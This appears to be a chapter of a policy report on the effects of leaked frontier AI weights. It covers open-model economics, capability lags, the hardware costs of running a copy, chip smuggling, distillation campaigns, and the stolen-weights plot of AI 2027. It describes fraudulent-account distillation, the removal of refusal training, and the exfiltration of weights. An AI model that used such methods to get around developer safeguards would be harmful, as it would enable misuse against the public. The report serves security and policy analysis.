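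When one part of a product becomes free, profits tend to move to whoever owns the parts that are still scarce. Taboga compares this to the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Free web-server software made websites cheaper to build, which increased demand for the databases and computing services that companies still charged for. Microsoft first fought Linux, a free operating system, but later made money running it for customers in its data centres. Nvidia is in a similar position today. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell more chips.

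Moonshot ran short of one of these assets, computing capacity, within three days of K3's launch. On 19 July it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its computers for existing subscribers. According to The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push*, requests had far exceeded forecasts for 48 hours. American export controls had made advanced chips hard for Chinese companies to get. Analysts expected few users to run K3 themselves because of the hardware a model of its size needs.

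Once the weights were out, other companies could help serve K3. Willison found seven of them offering it on 27 July through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Most charged exactly what Moonshot did, even though they had paid nothing to train the model. Moonshot's price may already have been close to the cost of the chips, or its licence may have discouraged them from undercutting it, since it required large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Chips were scarce. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only three- or fourfold.

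Moonshot grew even though it published K3's weights. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, up from $300 million in June, and reports that its valuation rose from $20 billion in May to about $50 billion in October. Much of that growth probably came from the quality of K3, and a closed K3 might have earned more. But a company can evidently sell access to a model that anyone can download, at least when the model is too large for most people to run.

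The longer record since R1's release also fits Taboga's account. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose almost 40-fold, from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Their share of the total fell from 64% to 23% because use of other models grew even faster. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026, so the fear that drove down its share price in January 2025 has not come true so far.

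R1 may have been too weak a competitor to test the theory. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" must be an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, the calm after R1 is weak evidence of what happens when the free model is a real substitute. K3 is a better test, but it has been running for only a few months.

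### Who pays for the next model

By contrast, Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, argues in Palladium Magazine that free weights destroy the income that pays for training. Research and training can account for more than half of a leading laboratory's computing costs. If a developer spends $1 on research and training for every $1 it spends running its models for customers, it has to earn $2 to break even, while a company that has downloaded someone else's weights needs only $1. If the developer matches that price, it has nothing left for the next model.

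Francis thinks the damage would extend beyond the companies to the US military, whose AI depends on models that private investors finance for civilian customers. If those customers leave, the country loses a source of military strength that it never had to pay for. Francis therefore proposes that the US government guarantee or directly finance the training of the most capable models and keep their full abilities for itself and its partners.

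Some customers are looking for cheaper models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Taboga mentions that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

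Customers also seem less loyal than they were. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, even though open models offered about 90% of their performance for much less money. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, and open ones cost $0.23. The four American companies still had a 62% share in January 2026, and most of the fall to 23% came in the next six months, before K3's weights were available. OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to change models, so its customers probably switch sooner than a bank or a hospital would, but the rest of the market may follow.

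Money for training is still available, however. Epoch AI counted $156.1 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $770 billion for the year. Those figures predate K3, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in the quarter when K3 came out. Tunguz (2026), an investor, expects closed models to keep leading, open ones to keep copying them, and the pressure to make everyone work faster. Anthropic responded within days of K3's launch by releasing Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

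Francis's arithmetic is sound for customers who want the cheapest tokens of a given quality, but so far there have been too few of them to shrink the leading laboratories' income. That could change if open models keep taking market share at the pace of early 2026 and total demand grows more slowly.

One leak would probably do less harm to investment than a steady supply of free models. The developer has already spent the money on the leaked model, so its investors mainly care about what the next one will earn. According to release dates in Epoch AI's database, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after 73 days, and Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 after 70. A developer working at that pace would soon have something better to sell than the leaked model, much as NovelAI eventually did. The outlook would be much worse if the leak came from a weakness the developer could not fix. Investors would then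 have to assume that every later model might leak too, and Francis's argument would apply in full.

### Selling a model that nobody may license

The companies that offered K3 on its first day had a licence from Moonshot and eleven days' notice that the weights were coming, but companies would have neither after a leak. Legal risk would keep large companies away from leaked weights, and cloud companies would have a further reason to avoid them, because the owner could be one of their biggest customers. The price competition that Francis fears would therefore happen mostly outside the ordinary market, among hosts that American and European courts cannot easily reach.

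A leaked model would also come without support. A developer that publishes a model on purpose usually explains how to run it and fixes mistakes in the first version. After a leak, volunteers would have to do both themselves, which would be harder for a model spread over many data-centre chips than it was for LLaMA.

Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and that a downloaded file comes with no indemnity (a promise to cover a customer's legal costs). Such a customer could at least pay a hosting company to take on some of that responsibility for K3, but might itself be taken to court for using leaked weights.

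For these reasons, a leak would probably take fewer law-abiding customers from the developer than a competitor's planned release of an equally good model would. The developer would also get little of what Moonshot gained. Moonshot chose when to publish and had a subscription ready for the people K3 attracted. After a leak, the developer would be dealing with regulators and worried customers, and anyone who wanted its model lawfully could already buy it.

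### How far behind the open models are

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are less than a year behind closed ones, but this estimate is too imprecise to determine how much a leak would add to what open models already offer. Several groups have measured the lag more precisely.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Using an index that combines results from many tests, it calculated, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, how long it had been since the best available open-weight model would last have matched the best closed model. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

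Epoch AI used a lenient standard for when an open model had caught up. Because test scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. The true gap may be even wider, because closed companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers could not see in advance.

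The second problem shows up in other comparisons. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind. The model looked about equal to the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it fell behind on tests that CAISI had fixed beforehand.

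Cyberattack skills matter more for a leak than general ability does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures them directly. AISI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. The model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

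The lag has probably not shrunk much since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two results don't establish a trend.

| Published | Group | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 |
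| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

A model's rank on a general index can be a poor guide to its cyber capabilities. K3 ranked third in the world on one such index but was far behind the strongest models in the tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

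K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It was still much less reliable than the leading models, but an attacker who can try many times may care less about reliability than about whether a model can succeed at all.

This also makes K3's release a limited guide to the effects of a leak. K3 gave the market near-frontier ability in office work and programming, but without the attack skills of the best closed models, whereas a leaked frontier model would have both.

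### How much sooner the public would have the model

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much sooner a leak would make a capability public. Suppose a model leaks three months before its planned release, and open-weight developers would have matched it four months after that release. The leak would then let the public download a model that good 3 + 4 = 7 months early.

To translate months into ability, one can use the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If *h* is the number of months before the planned release, *L* the lag and *d* the doubling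 time, the leak multiplies the longest task that a public model can handle by

2^((*h* + *L*) / *d*)

In the example, 7 / 3.6 is 1.94, or about two doublings, so the task length grows 3.8 times. If the leaked model had a 50% success rate on 24-hour tasks, the best model already downloadable on the day of the leak would have had the same success rate on tasks of a little over six hours. This assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate.

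| Time of leak | With a four-month lag | With a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| On release day | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Three months before release | 3.8 times | 6.9 times |
| Six months before release | 6.9 times | 12 times |

The leak would bring the ability forward by the full seven months only for people the developer would have refused and for uses its safeguards would have blocked. A law-abiding company could have opened an account on release day, so it would get the ability three months earlier, a gain of 1.8 times in task length.

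The leak would also raise public capability only once. Open-weight developers would reach the leaked model's level seven months later, and public capability would then be back on its old path unless people had used the model to get ahead of that path.

The doubling time in this calculation is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A change of that size would put the example's result between 3.4 and 4.5 times. The horizons themselves are less certain, and some variations of the analysis changed them by a factor of more than two.

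Performance on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If Naam is right, a leak would still arrive seven months early, but those months would matter less in practice.

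A leak from inside a laboratory could cause a larger jump than any in the table. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, have no planned release, so the lag has no start date. The published lags might not apply to such models anyway, because they measure how long open-weight developers take to match models already on sale. Some of those developers may be catching up partly through distillation, which they cannot use on a model that outsiders cannot query. Without a leak, the public could wait considerably longer than seven months for an equally capable model.

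## Chip smuggling, distillation and who could use leaked weights

A leak would let anyone download a frontier model months early, but running it takes chips that few people own. The number of chips needed depends on the model's size, which the developers of closed models keep secret. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is a reasonable stand-in because it performed nearly as well as the best closed models and its files are public.

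### The hardware for one copy

If each weight takes four bits, or half a byte, 2.8 trillion weights fill

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes

which is 1.4 terabytes. K3's published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some weights more precisely. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold nearly all of this in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight, and the newer ones have much more memory:

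| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed for K3's files | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 3 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 2 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 1 |

A server of eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of memory. After loading K3, it has roughly 740 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, lists several bulk purchases at about $25,000 per H100. At that price, the 24 H100s in three servers cost $600,000. Renting is much cheaper for short jobs. Rental prices vary widely, but at a round $5 per chip-hour, eight B300s cost $960 a day.

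One server can also run several agents at once, each an instance of the model working on its own task. Suppose it runs ten, which K3's price suggests is about right. At $15 per million output tokens, a host with no other income would need to produce about 740 tokens per second to cover $960 a day, enough for ten agents at 74 tokens per second each. Agents that read very long documents would need more memory, so fewer would fit.

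| Agents | Servers of eight B300s | Rent per day | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $960 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $96,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $960,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $9.6 million | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $96 million | 2 million |

In the last column, each B300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The figures cover inference only. Agents doing AI research would also need chips for their experiments, which could easily take more computing power than running the agents.

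### From a home computer to a state

An individual could store the model at home but could run it only very slowly. A computer without enough memory to hold the weights can read them from its disk as it needs them. If K3 uses the same share of its weights for each token as DeepSeek's R1, about one in 18, the computer would have to read about 77 gigabytes per token. A fast disk would take 11 seconds to do that, which is about as slow as LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi in 2023. A page of text would take two hours, and a model that reasons at length before it answers could take more than a day.

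Most individuals would therefore rent a server for a day or, more likely, buy answers from someone who had rented one. A host outside the reach of American and European courts could sell access to a leaked model by the token, as other companies do with K3. At K3's price, 100,000 tokens of output, about the length of a short novel, would cost $1.50.

Criminal groups could afford to rent their own server. Rent is about $29,000 a month, so even the small ransom that WannaCry collected, about $140,000, would cover almost five months. They could also pay with stolen cards or use machines they had broken into. There is plenty of hardware to rent. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) sold between 2022 and 2025, about 9 million are on the commercial rental market.

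A company with a few hundred engineers could pay $35 million a year for a thousand agents, and many such companies already spend similar amounts on commercial models. Its main obstacle would be the legal risk of using a leaked model. A company in a country whose courts would ignore the developer's claims would be much freer to use one.

Running 100,000 agents would cost about $3.5 billion a year, so only a state or one of the largest technology companies could do it. China would have more trouble getting the chips than the money, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

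### How chips reach China anyway

American prosecutors have brought a series of smuggling cases over the past two years. In December 2025 they announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that led to guilty pleas by a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to fund the scheme. Prosecutors also charged two other men, alleging that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, SANDKYAN, and described the chips as generic computer parts.

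The largest case is more than fifteen times the size of Gatekeeper. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, as China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reported. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the third defendant is at large, and Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

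EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how the group allegedly got past inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site, but prosecutors say that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. Before a US Commerce Department visit that December, Sun and others allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to other machines.

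Other schemes relied on buyers that looked harmless. Prosecutors in Tampa say that a property company that had never completed a property deal bought chips bound for China. Many shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need a licence until recently. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reports that one chief executive allegedly used false paperwork to send $300 million worth of Nvidia servers along this route. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers reached China, enough to run 74 copies of a model the size of K3.

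These prosecutions have probably raised the cost of smuggling, but the official penalties overstate how tough enforcement against chip smugglers is. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal sales of semiconductor technology to China. Most of that came from two cases that weren't about AI chips. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million, for shipping chipmaking equipment, and the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million.

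### Estimating the smuggled total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of the AI computing power in China at the time, and about as much as xAI had. At the top of the range, smugglers would have brought in more than China bought legally or made itself.

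Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach the figure. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate, based on how many vendors sell smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each one sells, was about 700,000.

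The two results agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence for both is weak. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. One is Super Micro, where the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026), but nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. The detection rate is also a guess, based partly on how often the authorities catch tax evaders and corporate fraudsters.

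Other evidence also suggests that banned chips are reaching China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including B200s in ready-built racks, had entered China in three months of 2025. In trade records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap of about $3 billion as consistent with smuggling.

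### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also used advanced chips without bringing them into China. Until November 2026 they could generally rent computing power in foreign data centres legally, and some physically carried their training data to Southeast Asia. With a leaked model they would not need to carry data there, because they could download the weights directly to the data centre.

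In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced a rule meant to close this route. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The same rule removes the export classification for model weights.

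The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule would probably do less to stop those companies from running a leaked model. The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough to run about 30 copies of K3.

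The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. A company training a large model needs thousands of chips in constant contact, so it would quickly exceed the threshold. Copies of a finished model do not need to communicate, so a customer could spread them over many unconnected sites. It is unclear whether BIS would accept this as lawful, but it would be harder to detect than one large training run.

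Enforcement also depends on knowing who the customer is. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips. Some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

American policy has meanwhile loosened in another respect. On the day the Justice Department announced Gatekeeper, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). In January 2026 BIS began considering such sales case by case. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow sales of up to a million chips. H200s are about as fast as H100s but have more memory, which makes them well suited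 to inference. A million of them could hold more than 60,000 copies of K3, at two servers per copy.

### Could export controls contain a leak?

Export controls would not stop China from using leaked weights. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ten thousand agents would use about 1% of that, and 100,000 about 10%. If the government considered the work important enough, it could requisition the chips from other users within weeks.

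The controls would limit larger-scale use. Running a million agents would take all the computing power China had at the end of 2025, leaving none for training, experiments or the hundreds of millions of people who use Chinese AI services. Moonshot already had to turn away new subscribers in July. The United States could run several times as many agents. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an opinion piece that favours sanctions, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%.

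A leak would still weaken the controls, because they obstruct training much more than inference. A country that lacks the chips to train a model like Astra might easily have enough to run a leaked copy. Smugglers often sell chips in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred. Such scattered lots are almost useless for training a frontier model, but 24 H100s can run a copy of a finished one. If Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of smuggled chips is right and buyers grouped them suitably, those chips alone could run about 27,000 copies.

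China would still have to make the model work on whatever chips it had. The developer would have written the model's software for particular hardware. Adapting it to Chinese-made chips could take skilled engineers weeks or months, which would delay a state that had such engineers but not stop it.

### How distillation works

Chinese developers already get some of the benefit of American models without their weights, through distillation. A developer writes or collects many prompts, such as programming problems or tasks that require several tools, sends them to a stronger model (the "teacher"), and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model (the "student") to produce the good ones. It can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts and reward the student for high marks.

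A student learns less from the teacher's text than it could from the teacher's weights. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 97% to "Canberra" and 2% to "Sydney". Someone with an ordinary account usually sees only the chosen word, *w*, and trains the student to minimise

−log *q*(*w*)

where *q* is the probability the student gives to that word. Someone with the weights can see the teacher's probability *p* for every possible word *v* and minimise

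−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

instead. Each token then also teaches the student which alternatives the teacher considered and how sure it was. The student can reach a given quality with fewer examples, and the developer can collect as many as its chips allow without anyone closing its accounts.

### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 300 times the number of examples Stanford used for Alpaca. According to Just Security, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and concentrated on programming and tool use. Moonshot also sought tool use and reasoning over long tasks, while DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to train its own model.

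The companies bought access through commercial proxy services, which pass on requests under other people's names. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic to hide them. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had disguised the source of their requests.

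In April the White House made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi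 K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly only in the summer of 2026, and K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot must have worked very quickly.

The agencies probably have evidence that they cannot publish, but parts of their account are hard to accept as written. They say DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before several of those models existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later versions of V3.

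The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is also hard to test. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions needed for a model's initial training, though they could make up much of its later training in reasoning and tool use. Just Security, which supports a strong response, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability any one campaign transferred.

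China has threatened to retaliate if the United States acts on the accusations, warning of "countermeasures" against any attempt to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Critics of the American position point out that distillation is a standard research technique, which the agencies acknowledge, and that American companies trained their own models on text they took from the internet, often without permission.

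### What weights would add

Distillation reduces the marginal effect of a leak, since a Chinese laboratory that has spent months training on Claude's answers already has some of what the weights would give it. In terms of Commey's model, distillation shortens the wait for a substitute. A leak would matter more if American developers became better at preventing distillation. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. But Martindale describes a method that is harder to block, in which a distiller buys other people's conversations with a model and needs no account of its own.

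K3 also shows the limits of distillation. Moonshot allegedly trained it on outputs from Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, one of the best models in the world at cyberattack. Yet K3 scored far below the strongest models in the British and American cyber tests. One likely reason is that Fable's safeguards block the requests that would have revealed those skills. Another is that Moonshot was more interested in programming and office work. In either case, distillation can copy only the skills that appear in the outputs collected, while someone who steals or downloads the weights gets the full model, including its cyberattack skills.

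| | Distillation through accounts | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Answers to the prompts it sent | The whole model, including abilities nobody has asked about |
| Skills behind safeguards | Mostly missing | Present, once the user removes the refusal training |
| Unreleased models | Out of reach | Available if they leak |
| What the user needs | A good model of its own and chips to train it | Chips for inference |
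| What the developer can do | Close accounts or alter answers | Almost nothing |

The biggest factor in who benefits is that distillation requires a good model of one's own. Gudibande found in 2023 that weak open models learned ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Moonshot and DeepSeek can do much better because their own base models are strong, but a criminal group or a small country has no comparable model to start from, so for them distillation is a poor substitute for a leak.

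Leaked weights would also make distillation more dangerous. Anyone with a few servers could use the leaked model to train smaller ones that run on ordinary computers. They would have access to its full output probabilities, and refusals would not limit what they could collect. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models tend to have weaker safeguards than the models they learn from anyway. The smaller models would probably lose some of the original's hardest skills, but people without the hardware to run the original could use them.

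### Is hardware the real limit?

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has testified that China's lack of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. If so, a leak might matter much less than people fear, because the weights would be useless without chips that only a few countries and companies have.

Pottinger's argument holds for work that needs large numbers of agents, such as automating AI research, analysing a whole population's communications, or serving millions of customers. Two countries with the same weights would get very different results from such work if one had five times as many chips. K3 is some evidence for the argument, since most of the companies that first offered its free weights charged as much as Moonshot did.

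It fails for harms that require little inference. Renting a whole B300 server for as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over the Zero Energy test network would have cost about $620, assuming that the model fits on one server and runs at a similar speed. Ransomware gangs regularly demand thousands of times as much. A state attacking a hundred targets at once would need perhaps a hundred servers, fewer than the Taiwanese defendants allegedly tried to smuggle.

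Biological misuse would need even less computing power. Someone who asked a model 300 questions over several months and received 3,000 tokens per answer would use 900,000 tokens, which cost less than $14 at K3's price. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, which export controls on chips do not restrict. Safeguards and monitoring are the main limits a developer can place on uses like these, and a leak removes both.

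The hardware barrier also falls over time, while leaked weights stay available. An H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a B300 has 288. The extra memory alone cut the number of chips needed to hold K3's files from 20 to six. Better software also lowers the barrier, as it did for phones in the weeks after LLaMA leaked.

Rental prices may not fall as quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but demand for tokens has been growing faster. As long as that continues, chip owners can charge high prices. Those prices will hardly affect someone who wants a few hundred answers, but anyone who wants to run 100,000 agents will have to outbid companies with paying customers.

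## Stolen weights in the AI 2027 scenario and in war games

A shortage of chips also holds China back in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a widely read story about stolen weights. It describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Its two main companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, are fictional stand-ins for the leading American and Chinese developers. The writers, who include a former OpenAI researcher, meant the story as a forecast and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

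### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to reach.

In AI 2027, China waits for a more advanced model before stealing OpenBrain's weights. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic research (the search for better training methods). The company decides not to release it. In February, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights, a three-terabyte file, in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. Monitoring software detects the unusual traffic, and the company tells the White House.

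China now has an automated AI researcher that it did not have to train, but it still has only half as much computing power as OpenBrain. Its chips are also older and of mixed types, which makes them hard to use together. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 solves much of this problem within about a month by improving the software that runs the chips. In August, DeepCent still works at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. Anthropic, which has published two scenarios of its own for 2028, also calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI.

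By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but it is further behind in ability, so the theft was less successful than the shorter gap suggests. In early 2026, AI made OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, so a six-month lead was worth about 6 × 1.5 = 9 months of ordinary research. The factor is 10 in June 2027 and 25 by August, so a two-month lead is then worth at least 2 × 10 = 20 months.

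The American government responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. In the following months, Washington requires security clearances at OpenBrain, taps employees' phones, tightens chip exports and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers.

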